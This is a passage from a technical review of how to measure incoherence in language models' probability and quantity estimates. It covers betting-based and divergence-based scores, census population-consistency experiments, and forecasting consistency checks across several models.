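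The same error in the total counts for more when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.89 and its opposite 0.01, the total misses 1 by 0.1, just as it does with 0.5 and 0.6, but the trader's profit is about 0.057, more than five times as large. This is because the trader's reward depends on the ratio between the new price and the old one. A probability of 0.89 for the event implies 0.11 for its opposite, which is eleven times the stated 0.01. In the other case, the implied probability is 0.5 and the stated one is 0.6, a factor of only 1.2. Paleka and colleagues argue that treating the two cases alike would be counterintuitive in many applications. This seems right for a question such as whether a dam will fail, where 1% and 11% would lead to very different precautions. But using ratios also makes the score sensitive to how a model rounds small probabilities.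 If a model gives both an event and its opposite a probability of 1, the profit is infinite.

Paleka and colleagues also derive a formula for conditional probabilities. The market for a conditional question cancels all trades if the condition fails. The profit is the same as if the model had given one event two probabilities, its stated probability of "A and B" and the product of its probabilities for A and for B given A. Suppose the model puts the chance of a recession at 0.2, the chance of losing a job in a recession at 0.3, and the chance of both at 0.1. The product is 0.06, so the profit is about 0.006. For most of their other rules, the formulas are too unwieldy to derive by hand, so they compute the profit numerically.

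### Divergence from the nearest coherent answers

Hess and Levine define incoherence without any betting, as a distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. Their distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For an event with a stated probability of q and a coherent probability of r, it is

r × log(r / q) + (1 − r) × log((1 − r) / (1 − q)).

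They add this up over all the events and choose the coherent probabilities that minimize the sum. For 0.5 and 0.6, the minimum is about 0.01, the same as the market maker's loss.

The two measures match because the divergence for one event is also the average profit of a trader who moves its price from q to r when its true probability is r. Suppose a trader plays the earlier game against an opponent who chooses a distribution over the outcomes. If the opponent moves first, the trader does best by moving each event's price to its probability under that distribution, which earns the sum of the divergences on average. The opponent therefore picks the coherent probabilities that minimise this sum. The order of moves again makes no difference, so for any set of unconditional events, Hess and Levine's measure equals the profit measure of Paleka and colleagues.

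Hess and Levine prove that only one coherent set of probabilities attains the minimum, as long as the minimum is finite. This is useful for anyone who wants to replace a model's answers with the nearest coherent ones. Under the largest-gap measure, many coherent sets may be equally near. If two answers that should add up to 1 add up to 1.1, and an unrelated pair is already coherent, the largest gap is 0.05, and shifting the second pair's answers by up to 0.05 doesn't increase it.

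Hess and Levine also consider the divergence with q and r swapped. This version stays finite even when a model assigns probability 1 to both an event and its opposite, because the divergence between those answers and a coherent forecast of 0.5 for each is 2 × log 2, or about 1.39.

### Comparing the gap with sampling noise

The second measure of Paleka and colleagues, drawn from statistical testing, compares a model's answers with those of an imagined forecaster. This forecaster runs a good simulator of the world n times, separately for each question, and reports how often the event occurs. Its picture of the world is consistent, but its answers rarely satisfy the rules exactly, because each has a random error with variance p × (1 − p) / n, where p is the event's probability in the simulator. The measure tests whether the model's answers break the rules by more than this forecaster's would.

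For an event and its opposite, their score is

|p + q − 1| / √( p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q) + 0.001 ).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both answers are 0 or 1. Multiplying the score by √n converts it to a number of standard deviations. They set n at 400 and count a violation when the miss exceeds 2.58 standard deviations, which is a score of 0.129. The imaginary forecaster would miss by more than that about 1% of the time. The answers 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 and fail, while 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and pass.

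This measure also gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1, because simulated frequencies vary less there. An event with a probability of 0.01 will almost never occur in 10% of 400 runs. The answers 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.303, which is about six standard deviations.

For rules that involve products, Paleka and colleagues approximate how the errors in the separate answers combine. In the recession example from the previous section, the overall chance of losing the job must be 0.10. Their formula gives a stated overall chance of 0.15 a score of about 0.119, which passes, and a stated chance of 0.16 a score of about 0.140, which fails. The test is lenient, since it accepts an overall chance 50% higher than it should be.

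Paleka and colleagues chose the number 400 to set how strict the test is, and did not estimate it from how much any model's answers vary. A model that gives nearly identical answers every time could therefore pass with a mismatch that noise can't explain, while a very noisy model could fail without any persistent incoherence. Separating noise from persistent incoherence requires repeated or reworded questions, which a later section covers.

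### Bets on means and variances

Since a stated expectation also acts as a fair price, the betting approach works for quantities that aren't simply true or false.

Suppose a model expects 10 cars on a ferry and, in a separate query, expects the square of the number of cars to be 90. Both figures look plausible, but together they imply a variance of 90 − 10² = −10. A bettor can exploit this as follows:

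1. Sell 20 units of X, the number of cars, at 10 each. This brings in 200.
2. Buy one unit of X² for 90.
3. Set aside 100 in cash.

The bettor has 200 − 90 − 100 = 10 left over at the start. When the ferry sails, the bettor receives X², pays out 20 × X and still has the 100 in cash. These add up to

X² − 20 × X + 100 = (X − 10)²,

which is never negative. If 10 cars turn up, the bettor ends with exactly 10, and if 14 turn up, with 26. The guaranteed profit equals the size of the negative variance. This is true in general: with a stated mean of m, the bettor sells 2m units of X, buys one unit of X² and sets aside m².

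Turning this profit into a score is harder than for probabilities because the profit per unit staked depends on the unit of counting. The bettor above staked 21 units in total for a profit of 10, or about 0.48 per unit. If the model had counted cars in tens, it would have given the same forecasts as 1 and 0.9. The equivalent bet would then sell 2 units and buy 1, for a profit of 0.1 on a total stake of 3, or about 0.03 per unit. Probabilities avoid this problem because every bet pays either 0 or 1.

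One remedy is to rescale each quantity to run from 0 to 1. If the ferry holds 20 cars, the share of places filled has a stated mean of 0.5, and its square has a stated mean of 0.225. The same kind of bet then earns 0.025 on a total stake of 2, or 0.0125 per unit, however the cars are counted. This works only for quantities with a known maximum. For totals of positive quantities, such as populations, reporting the mismatch as a percentage of the total is simpler, as in the census study.

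### How the measures differ

The table below applies the measures to three pairs of answers about an event and its opposite. Hess and Levine's measure gives the same figures as the market maker.

| Measure | Unit | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.89 and 0.01 | 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit (Andrews and Sarkar) | Profit per unit staked | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Market-maker profit (Paleka and colleagues) | Profit in a market with a subsidy of $1 | 0.010 | 0.057 | Infinite |
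| Sampling score (Paleka and colleagues) | Standard deviations, divided by √n | 0.143 | 0.303 | 31.6 |

The number of questions affects the measures differently. The bettor's profit in Andrews and Sarkar's measure never falls when a researcher adds questions, because the bettor can ignore the new ones. If the new questions have no logical connection to the old ones, the profit for the whole set is the larger of the two separate profits. The market maker's losses add up, so two unrelated pairs with the same error give twice the profit of one. Paleka and colleagues use this profit as a common unit to combine scores from different rules.

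Because the total stake is capped, the same error also gives a smaller arbitrage profit when it involves more answers. If a model's probabilities for n mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, add up to 1.1, a bettor who sells 1/n of a bet on each is sure to make 0.1/n. That is 0.05 for two outcomes and 0.01 for ten. The arbitrage profit on a long list can therefore be low even when the total is far from 1, so comparisons between models are only fair if they use the same questions.

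Small errors from noise count for more in Andrews and Sarkar's measure than in the market-maker measure, because theirs grows in proportion to the error. Ten pairs of answers that each miss by 0.01 add as much to the average arbitrage profit as one pair that misses by 0.1. In the market-maker measure, it takes a hundred of the smaller misses to equal the larger one when the answers are near 0.5. But none of the scores can be negative, so noise pushes all of them upward, and averaging scores over many questions doesn't remove this bias. To reduce it, a researcher has to average several answers to each question before computing the score.

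A model's calibration error can be smaller than its score. Kato gives an example with four equally common cases, in which a model's answers for an event and its opposite are 0 and 0.5, 1 and 0.5, 0 and 0.75, and 1 and 0.25. The average gap to the nearest coherent answers is 3/16. Suppose the first answer is always right. The answer 0.5 is then calibrated too, because the opposite happens in half of the cases where the model gives it. The only miscalibrated answers are 0.75, which should have been 1, and 0.25, which should have been 0. Averaged over both questions and all four cases, the calibration error is 1/16. Kato proves that no pattern of outcomes would make it smaller, so without seeing the outcomes, we can establish only that the error is at least 1/16. Kato also shows that a mismatch between two such answers isn't enough to tell which one is miscalibrated, because for either answer,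 some possible pattern of outcomes would make it perfectly calibrated and put all the error in the other.

The thresholds differ too. Any arbitrage profit above the rounding limit shows that the answers are incoherent, but how much incoherence is acceptable depends on the use. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the market-maker profit reaches 0.01, a threshold they chose to correspond to a forecaster who gives the two main parties a combined 110% chance of winning the US presidency. The threshold is stricter for probabilities near 0 or 1, so the answers 0.98 and 0.06 fail although they add up to only 1.04. The answers 0.5 and 0.59 pass both of their tests but have an arbitrage profit of 0.045, four times that in the stock example. The share of checks that a model fails therefore means little unless the measure and the threshold are known.

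## Experiments on estimated quantities: totals, parts and spreads

The US Census Bureau divides counties into tracts and tracts into block groups. Cook County, which contains Chicago, has 1,332 tracts and 4,002 block groups, or about three per tract. The populations of a tract's block groups must add up to the tract's population, and Shah and colleagues used this rule to build the most detailed test of linked quantities so far. They measure the gap between a model's estimate for a tract and the sum of its estimates for that tract's block groups, as a percentage of the tract estimate.

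### Thirty tracts and nine settings

The first of the two experiments used 30 tracts, six from each fifth of the county's tracts ranked by income. Each tract had two to five block groups, for a total of 89. Each prompt covered one area and gave its type, census code, land area, the coordinates of a point inside it, and a description such as "Block Group 1 of Census Tract 6609 in the Chicago Lawn community area". It then asked for the area's population and median household income in the Census Bureau's 2018–2022 survey, and told the model to give its best estimates even if it was uncertain.

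The two main models, gpt-6.1-sol and grok-4.7, answered every question three times at low reasoning effort. When the three answers for each area were averaged, the median mismatch was 12.0% for gpt-6.1-sol and 12.6% for grok-4.7. In the worst tract of a single run, gpt-6.1-sol's block groups added up to 42% more than its own answer for the tract. The worst figure for grok-4.7 was 78%.

Noise alone would produce some mismatch, since two answers about the same area typically differed by 12% to 14%. To estimate how much, Shah and colleagues adjusted each model's averaged answers until they added up exactly, put the run-to-run variation back in and measured the mismatch again. They repeated this 1,000 times under each of three assumptions about the noise. A perfectly coherent model would typically show a mismatch of 4.8% to 5.9% with gpt-6.1-sol's noise and 4.8% to 6.4% with grok-4.7's. No simulation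 produced a mismatch as large as those of the real models.

Seven further settings, where a setting is one model at one level of reasoning effort, had median mismatches between 12.6% and 21.4%, all larger than noise would produce. More reasoning made gpt-6.1-sol's answers steadier, but there was no sign that it made them more coherent. The median difference between two of its answers about the same tract fell from 12.0% at low effort to 10.0% at medium and 8.5% at high, while the mismatch rose from 12.0% to 12.6% and 13.4%. With 30 tracts, this small rise means little.

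The models were estimating rather than recalling, because recalled figures would have added up. The two main models' averaged tract answers also never exactly matched any of four published figures for the area.

The mismatch sometimes changed a conclusion as well as a total. Shah and colleagues listed the ten poorest tracts twice for each model, once using its tract answers and once using its block-group incomes averaged within each tract. The two lists differed by one tract for both models, whereas they are identical in the census data.

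### Three hundred tracts and a plan fixed beforehand

For the second experiment, Shah and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses, tests and exclusion rules before querying any model. They asked three OpenAI settings for the number of people and the number of housing units in 300 tracts and their 964 block groups, then compared the answers with the exact counts of the 2020 census. They predicted that the mismatch would be larger than noise could explain and would grow with the number of block groups. They also predicted that a tract with only one block group would get a lower figure when called a "block group", and that answers to joint queries would add up. All four predictions held for every setting and for both quantities.

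The median mismatch was between 16.0% and 28.6%. Part of the increase over the first experiment comes from the sample, which included all 49 of the county's tracts with six or seven block groups and 60 of the 164 with one. Among tracts with two to five block groups, gpt-6.1-sol's median mismatch in population was 12.1%, almost the same as in the first experiment.

The table gives the median difference between the sum of the block-group answers and the tract answer for population. A minus sign means the block-group answers add up to less than the tract answer.

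| Block groups in the tract | gpt-6.1-sol | gpt-6-luna | gpt-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17% | −27% | −29% |
| 2 | −2% | −12% | −7% |
| 3 | +9% | +1% | +10% |
| 4 | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| 5 | +29% | +16% | +30% |
| 6 or 7 | +37% | +24% | +44% |

The top row involves no addition, because a tract with one block group is the same piece of land as that block group. The two prompts gave the same coordinates and land area and differed only in the type of area, the code and the description. Even so, the models estimated 17% to 29% fewer residents when the prompt called the place a block group. These areas had a median of 1,526 residents. The typical block-group answers of gpt-6.1-sol and gpt-6-luna were 1,228 and 1,220, very close to 1,218, the median for all block groups in the county. By contrast, gpt-5.4's block-group answers were about right, but its tract answers were typically more than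 50% too high.

### How shrinkage breaks a sum

Shah and colleagues attribute the mismatch to shrinkage, in which an uncertain estimate is pulled toward a typical value. Statisticians shrink estimates deliberately. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the Fay–Herriot model as the standard one for groups with little data. The model pulls each group's estimate toward a prediction from the group's known characteristics, and pulls more strongly when the estimate is less precise.

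Suppose a typical block group has 1,200 people and a typical tract has 3,600. A forecaster who knows nothing else about an area will give these figures for every block group and every tract. The block group answers sum to the tract answer if the tract has three block groups. If it has two, they sum to 2,400, a third less than the tract answer, and if it has five, they sum to 6,000, two thirds more. The tract answer stays the same because the prompt doesn't mention the number of block groups. A forecaster with some local knowledge moves each answer part of the way from the typical value toward the truth, which reduces the mismatch without removing it.

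The models' answers show this pull. When one block group actually had ten times as many people as another, gpt-6.1-sol's answers typically differed by a factor of about four and grok-4.7's by a factor of 2.2. Shah and colleagues then replaced every block-group answer with the value that this average relationship predicts, and kept the tract answers. For gpt-6.1-sol, the sums of the predicted values exceeded the tract answers by 20% in tracts with four block groups and by 35% in those with five. The sums of the model's original answers exceeded them by 20% and 33%, although only two tracts had five block groups. The match was poorer for small tracts. For grok-4.7 in tracts with two block groups, the predicted values fell short by 1% and the original answers by 13%.

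Ordinary regressions, which predict an area's population from the facts in its prompt, provide better evidence. Shah and colleagues fitted one regression for tracts and another for block groups, using all the other areas in the county. A version that used only the typical size at each level had a median mismatch of 27.3% on the 30 tracts. Adding land area, location and community area in steps lowered it to between 12.3% and 16.8%. The three gpt-6.1-sol settings had medians between 12.0% and 13.4%. Like most of the models, the regressions fell short in tracts with two block groups and overshot in tracts with five.

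### How much of the mismatch would a sound Bayesian show?

A mismatch can result from limited information, so Shah and colleagues go too far in treating any mismatch as the model's own error on the grounds that the true populations always add up. Their regressions make sensible use of the prompts but have no information on how many block groups a tract has, and their estimates fail to add up by about as much as those of the best models. The regressions' typical error on tracts, 15% to 23%, is also close to gpt-6.1-sol's 15% to 19%, which suggests that the two had a similar amount of useful information. A perfect Bayesian who remembered the census tables would show no mismatch, but one who knew about as much as the regressions could show most or all of the 12% mismatch.

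The effect of the name "block group" has a similar explanation. Only about 4% of the county's block groups are whole tracts, so a forecaster who doesn't recognise the place should take "block group" as a sign that it is small and "tract" as a sign that it is larger. Such a forecaster could reasonably give different answers for the two names. But the result does show that the models failed to connect two descriptions of one place, even with identical coordinates and land areas.

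A Bayesian's gaps would also rise steadily from shortfall to excess across the table's rows, because the rows sort the tracts by a fact that the prompts left out. Across all tracts, though, a Bayesian's gaps should roughly cancel. Weighting the table's medians by how common each kind of tract is in the county gives an average gap of about +8% for gpt-6.1-sol, −2% for gpt-6-luna and +3% for gpt-5.4. This check is rough because the gaps should cancel in numbers of people, not percentages, but it suggests that much of the mismatch does cancel, though least for gpt-6.1-sol.

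The models also depart from the Bayesian ideal in another way. The block groups that a Bayesian estimates at 2,000 people should average about 2,000, and likewise for every other estimate. So if one estimate is ten times another, the true populations should also differ about tenfold. In the second experiment, they differed by a factor of only 3.6 for gpt-6.1-sol and about 2 for gpt-5.4. The models' estimates vary more than their knowledge justifies, which means the models shrink too little. Shrinking more would improve the estimates, but it might well make the mismatch worse, because the regression that gave every block group the same number had the largest mismatch of the four.

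A smaller complication is that a model asked for a "best estimate" might give a median instead of a mean. Suppose its uncertainty about each population follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed shape common for sizes, with a standard deviation on the natural-log scale of 0.4 for a block group and 0.2 for a tract. These values roughly fit the size of gpt-6.1-sol's errors in the first experiment. The medians are then about 8% and 2% below the means, so the block groups' medians add up to about 6% less than the tract's median even if their means add up to the tract's mean. This would help to explain block-group estimates that add up to too little, but in the larger tracts they add up to too much. Medians also can't explain the regressions' mismatch, because Shah and colleagues adjusted the regressions to predict means.

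A fairer test would put the same facts in every query. Two variants of the first experiment did this in part. When each prompt stated how many block groups the tract had, the mismatch fell from 12.0% to 9.7% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 17.2% to 12.0% for gpt-6-luna, but rose from 15.3% to 19.8% for gpt-5.4. When each block-group prompt quoted the model's own tract answer, none of the three improved. In this variant, gpt-5.4 divided the quoted total by about three for every tract. Three is the county's average number of block groups per tract, so this is a reasonable guess for a forecaster who doesn't know the actual number. No variant listed all of a tract's areas in every prompt and asked for only one figure at a time. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the models do not take their answers from one consistent table of populations, but much weaker evidence that they reason inconsistently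 from the same facts.

### Joint queries and reconciliation

Asking for a tract and all its block groups in one prompt removed the mismatch almost entirely, although the prompt never asked for the values to add up. In the first experiment, which tested such joint queries in five settings, the block-group values summed to within 1% of the tract total in every tract and run, except in 1% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers. The models did this by choosing a total and dividing it among the block groups, often in proportion to land area.

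The median error for block groups rose in four of the five settings, from 29.7% to 38.2% for gpt-5.4, and fell slightly for gpt-6.1-sol. The joint block-group answers fit the total, but they were no more accurate in any setting than an equal division of the same total would have been.

Reconciliation adjusts a model's separate answers after they are given so that they add up. In the simplest version, the new tract figure is the average of the tract answer and the block-group sum, and every block group is scaled to match. For Tract 6609, grok-4.7 gave 5,821 for the tract and 1,350, 1,254 and 1,842 for its three block groups, which add up to 4,446. The average is about 5,134, so each block group grows by about 15%. The census survey estimate for the tract was 5,631, so the adjustment made the tract figure less accurate. Across all 30 tracts, however, reconciliation lowered the median tract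 error in all nine settings, by 2.9 to 6.2 percentage points. In three settings, the improvement was clearly larger than chance variation between tracts.

In the second experiment, Shah and colleagues used about 145 tracts they had set aside to compare several ways of estimating a tract's population. The errors below are medians on the natural-log scale, where 0.18 means a typical answer is off by a factor of 1.2.

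| Estimate of the tract's population | gpt-6.1-sol | gpt-6-luna | gpt-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tract question, average of 3 answers | 0.180 | 0.276 | 0.292 |
| Tract question, average of 12 answers | 0.178 | 0.263 | 0.264 |
| Joint query | 0.175 | 0.256 | 0.280 |
| Average of tract answer and block-group sum | 0.144 | 0.200 | 0.189 |
| Block-group sum alone | 0.129 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| Number of block groups × average size | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.224 |

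Adding up the block-group answers was more accurate than asking about the tract directly, even when the direct question was asked twelve times, which took about as many queries. The gain therefore doesn't come only from averaging out noise. Some of it comes from knowing how many block groups there are. The last row uses only that number and an average size taken from the model's own figure for the county's population, yet it is more accurate than the direct answers of gpt-6-luna and gpt-5.4. The block-group sum is more accurate than the last row for all three models, so the separate answers also contain local information. Using the sum also leaves the block-group answers unchanged, while scaling them to the averaged total raised gpt-6.1-sol's block-group error from 0.179 to 0.208.

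Shah and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. A more elaborate correction, which they had specified in advance, did not reliably beat the simple methods. Reconciliation also helped the regressions, reducing their typical tract error across the county from 20.3% to 16.7%. This fits the view that much of the mismatch reflects information split between the prompts, which combining the answers brings back together.

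A large mismatch can also help identify individual tracts where the model's answer is far off. For grok-4.7, a mismatch threshold of 10% flagged nine of the ten tracts where the answer was more than 20% off, compared with six expected by chance. The same threshold worked for gpt-5.4, but Shah and colleagues report no similar success for the other settings.

### Whole populations and their subgroups

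Estimates for subgroups of people show the same advantage of parts over wholes. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) split a population in two, split each half again, and so on, and asked models about the groups at each level. They averaged the answers at each level, weighted by group size, and compared the results across levels. By the law of total probability, these averages should equal the model's direct estimate for the whole population. They found widespread violations across several subject areas and leading models.

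Wolf and colleagues looked most closely at persona prompting, in which a model answers as a member of a described group. Averages built from small groups often matched data from real people better than the model's direct estimate for the whole population did. They call this the macro fallacy. The pattern held when they split the population differently or changed the estimation task. They conclude that the models contain relevant information about subgroups but do not reliably use it in estimates for the whole population.

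Differences in the information prompts provide are a less plausible explanation for incoherence here than in the census study. A census prompt about a block group adds facts about a particular place, such as its land area, that the tract prompt leaves out. A phrase such as "people under 45" adds no facts about the population and only states a condition, which the law covers. But the law requires the forecaster's own weights, so a model with a mistaken idea of how many people are under 45 could miss the researcher's average and still be coherent. A persona also changes the model's role, so its answer may imitate one person instead of forecasting for a group. The comparison with real data is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the direct estimates left out something the models could supply.

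### The thin evidence on spreads

No published study appears to test whether language models' stated variances, covariances or correlations could all come from one distribution. The rules for these quantities are well established, but the closest experiments all measure something else.

One informal test did ask for a range as well as a central value. In the forum post *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, DanRKAlex (2026) asked six models how many species various groups of birds contain. The models gave a 10th, a 50th and a 90th percentile for each group, with a separate session for each. A genus can't have more species than the family it belongs to, and a family can't have more than its order. When one quantity can't exceed another, none of its percentiles can exceed the other's matching percentile, so the test works whether a model's central estimate is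 a mean or a median.

Only two answers strictly broke the rule, both from Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test. Haiku and two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also sometimes gave a genus and its family the same size, which is usually wrong, though the rule allows it. The test is easy, since a family often has many times as many species as one of its genera, and its author describes the sample of 54 per model as somewhat underpowered. The test is also weak evidence about spread, because a model could give far too narrow a range for every group and still keep the ranges in order.

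Percentiles of a single quantity must also be in order. *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (2026) gives an example that breaks this rule, a share-price forecast with a median of 105 and a 90th percentile of 100. Such errors can occur when a forecasting program produces each percentile independently. A language model that writes all the percentiles in one answer can easily keep them in order because the earlier ones are part of its input, so a real test would ask for each in a separate session.

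Repeatedly sampling a model's answers, instead of asking it for variances, cannot test the rule for the variance of a total, because answers from separate sessions are independent draws. If the sampled answers for each of five shops have a standard deviation of 2, the sum of five separately sampled answers will have a standard deviation of about 4.5 (the square root of 5 × 4), even if the model treats the shops' sales as rising and falling together. In that case the right figure could be as high as 10. Joint queries let the answers vary together, but each value then also depends on the ones already written.

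Sampling gives some idea of whether a model is uncertain in the right places. In their curve experiments, Lei and Cooper also calculated how much the curves that fit the given points differ at every other location. They checked whether the models' uncertainty, measured from repeated answers and from token probabilities, was larger where the curves differed more. With a neutral prompt, the relationship was often weak or negative. It improved when the prompt warned that the points did not determine a unique curve, though much less for joint queries than for separate ones.

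*Let's Think Var-by-Var* (2024) describes a method for reconciling a model's estimates. The model proposes relevant variables and numerical constraints on them, which may be noisy, and the method then looks for a distribution that satisfies the constraints as well as possible. On questions from three real datasets, the resulting probabilities were about as close to the data as the model's direct answers. This shows that a coherent distribution can be built from a model's statements, but it does not show how incoherent those statements were.

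More is known about how accurate stated means and spreads are. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate 178 averages and similar statistics from data on jobs, company finance and health. An example is the mean weight of US adults with diabetes whose blood mercury lies in a certain range. Combining criteria like these at random made it unlikely that a model had seen the answer. For each statistic, the model had to choose a type of distribution and state its parameters, which gave both an estimate and a measure of the model's uncertainty.

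Renda and colleagues compared these estimates with estimates from random samples of patients, companies or job advertisements. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than a sample of five on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the job questions. Against samples of 30, it was closer on 38%, 51% and 9%, respectively. Most models' average errors were no smaller than those of the five-case samples. Combining o4-mini's distribution with a sample usually gave a better estimate than the sample alone.

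The stated spreads were less helpful, because a model's confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy. Renda and colleagues also found that all the models tended to guess too high, so the true value fell in the lowest quarter of the stated distribution more than a quarter of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The spread in this benchmark is the model's uncertainty about an average, which is different from the variation between people. A model could be almost sure that the mean weight of a group is 85 kilograms and still expect individual weights to vary by 20 kilograms. Researchers testing stated variances would have to specify which of the two they are asking for, since the law of total variance applies to each separately. Because the benchmark measures only accuracy and calibration, its results don't show whether a model's answers are jointly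 coherent.

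## Consistency checks on questions about future events

Shah and colleagues could compare their models' answers with a census, but nobody can yet check a forecast about 2035. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* therefore tested whether models' forecasts of related events were consistent with each other. In one of its examples, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team eliminated there can't win.

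Each consistency check relies on a relation between questions that a person can verify. This relation constrains how the true answers can relate to each other. A tester searches for questions where the model's answers violate that constraint.

Fluri and colleagues first tried the idea on chess, where programs are far stronger than people. They gave the program Leela Chess Zero 200,000 random positions without pawns. Rotating or mirroring such a board doesn't change the game, but it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), in 0.6% of the positions. Letting the program search eight times as many positions, which makes it stronger, reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 but did not eliminate them.

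### Four tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Fluri and colleagues prepared 1,220 versions of 380 forecasting questions and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The models reasoned in writing before they answered. To reduce noise, the researchers asked each question several times and took the median answer.

The negation test used 175 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether women will hold more than half of the US Senate's seats in 2035 and whether they will hold half or fewer. The violation is how far the sum of the two probabilities is from 1. In the paraphrase test, each of 104 questions had three rewordings, and the violation is the largest difference between any two answers.

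The third test used quantities that can move in only one direction. The number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can't fall, and the men's 100-metre world record can't rise. The models forecast 50 such quantities for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. A violation score of 0 means the five forecasts were in the right order, and 1 means the order was fully reversed.

The last test used 51 pairs of events. By Bayes' rule, P(A) × P(B if A) must equal P(B) × P(A if B), because both products give the probability that A and B both happen. Here the violation is the square root of the difference between the products. The table gives the average violation and the share of cases with a "strong" violation (above 0.2).

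| Test | GPT-3.5-turbo, average | GPT-4, average | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong | GPT-4, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.34 | 0.10 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 0.21 | 0.13 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Order over time | 0.23 | 0.11 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 0.28 | 0.25 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on every check except the one based on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complex checks could therefore keep exposing errors even if models improve greatly.

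The rows are hard to compare, though, because the square root makes the Bayes test stricter. Suppose a model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, puts B at 0.5 if A happens, and puts A at 0.6 if B happens. The products are 0.25 and 0.30, and the square root of the difference is 0.22. An error of ten percentage points in one answer therefore counts as a strong violation, while the negation test requires an error of more than twenty points. The scale explains some of the high failure rate, but not the small improvement between the two models, which is still only about 20% when the averages are squared to roughly undo the square root.

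The test of order over time is lenient by comparison. Swapping the forecasts for two neighbouring years gives a violation of only 0.05, so a strong violation requires forecasts that are badly out of order. GPT-4's forecasts had strong violations for 8 of the 50 quantities. This is the only one of the four tests in which the model forecasts amounts instead of probabilities, and like the bird-species test, it works whether the forecasts are means or medians.

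Fluri and colleagues repeated the paraphrase test with four identical copies of each question and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

They also tried a prompt that told the model to write down the opposite question first and then answer both, which turns the negation test into something like a joint query. GPT-4's strong violations on that test fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Strong violations rose on the other tests, from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. Each increase is only five cases and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that improving on negation helped GPT-4 with the other rules.

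### Ten checks, built automatically

Paleka and colleagues automated the method to produce thousands of checks. They started from two sets of base questions. The first came from Metaculus and Manifold, websites where people forecast events or bet on them, and 242 of these questions passed a clarity test.

The second set came from news articles, which a language model turned into yes-or-no questions. Most questions made this way have the answer "yes", so the model also wrote variants with some details changed. For instance, a question about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest became one about wheat and sugarcane in Pakistan. A model with internet access then looked up the outcomes, with an error rate below 5%. This produced 2,621 news questions. All questions in both sets resolved between May and August 2024, after the training data of every tested model ended.

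GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, next wrote the linked questions. Given "Will the US pass a certain law?" and "Will Canada adopt a certain policy?", it would write a question about whether both will happen. Pairing questions at random would have produced odd combinations, such as a company's value conditional on a rice harvest in another country. A model therefore rated how relevant the questions in each of 2,000 possible combinations were to one another, and the researchers kept the highest-rated ones. Another model call rejected sets whose wording didn't match the intended logic. Otherwise, a coherent forecaster could fail a check because, for example, the "opposite" question didn't cover every case in which the answer to the original is no. Some faulty sets may remain, since a model did the checking.

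The forecasters were eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, some tested both with and without written reasoning. Each query contained one question and its exact resolution criteria, but no news articles. Most models answered 200 sets of market questions and 300 sets of news questions for each of ten rules. Paleka and colleagues scored the answers with the market-maker profit and the sampling score described earlier.

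They also built a long-term dataset with 900 base questions that resolve by or in 2028 and 300 linked sets per rule. One question is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 2028. They ran only one forecaster on this dataset, GPT-4o with written reasoning.

The table lists the ten rules and the share of sets that two of the models failed. A set counts as failed if its market-maker profit reaches the earlier threshold of 0.01.

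| Check | Rule | o1-mini, market questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) when A implies B | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 23% | 23% |
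| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B) and at most P(A) + P(B) | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(A if not B) | 47% | 45% | 35% |

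OpenAI's o1-mini was among the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and many of its failures were large. The average profit on its negation check for market questions was 0.07, the same as if it had assigned every event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.75.

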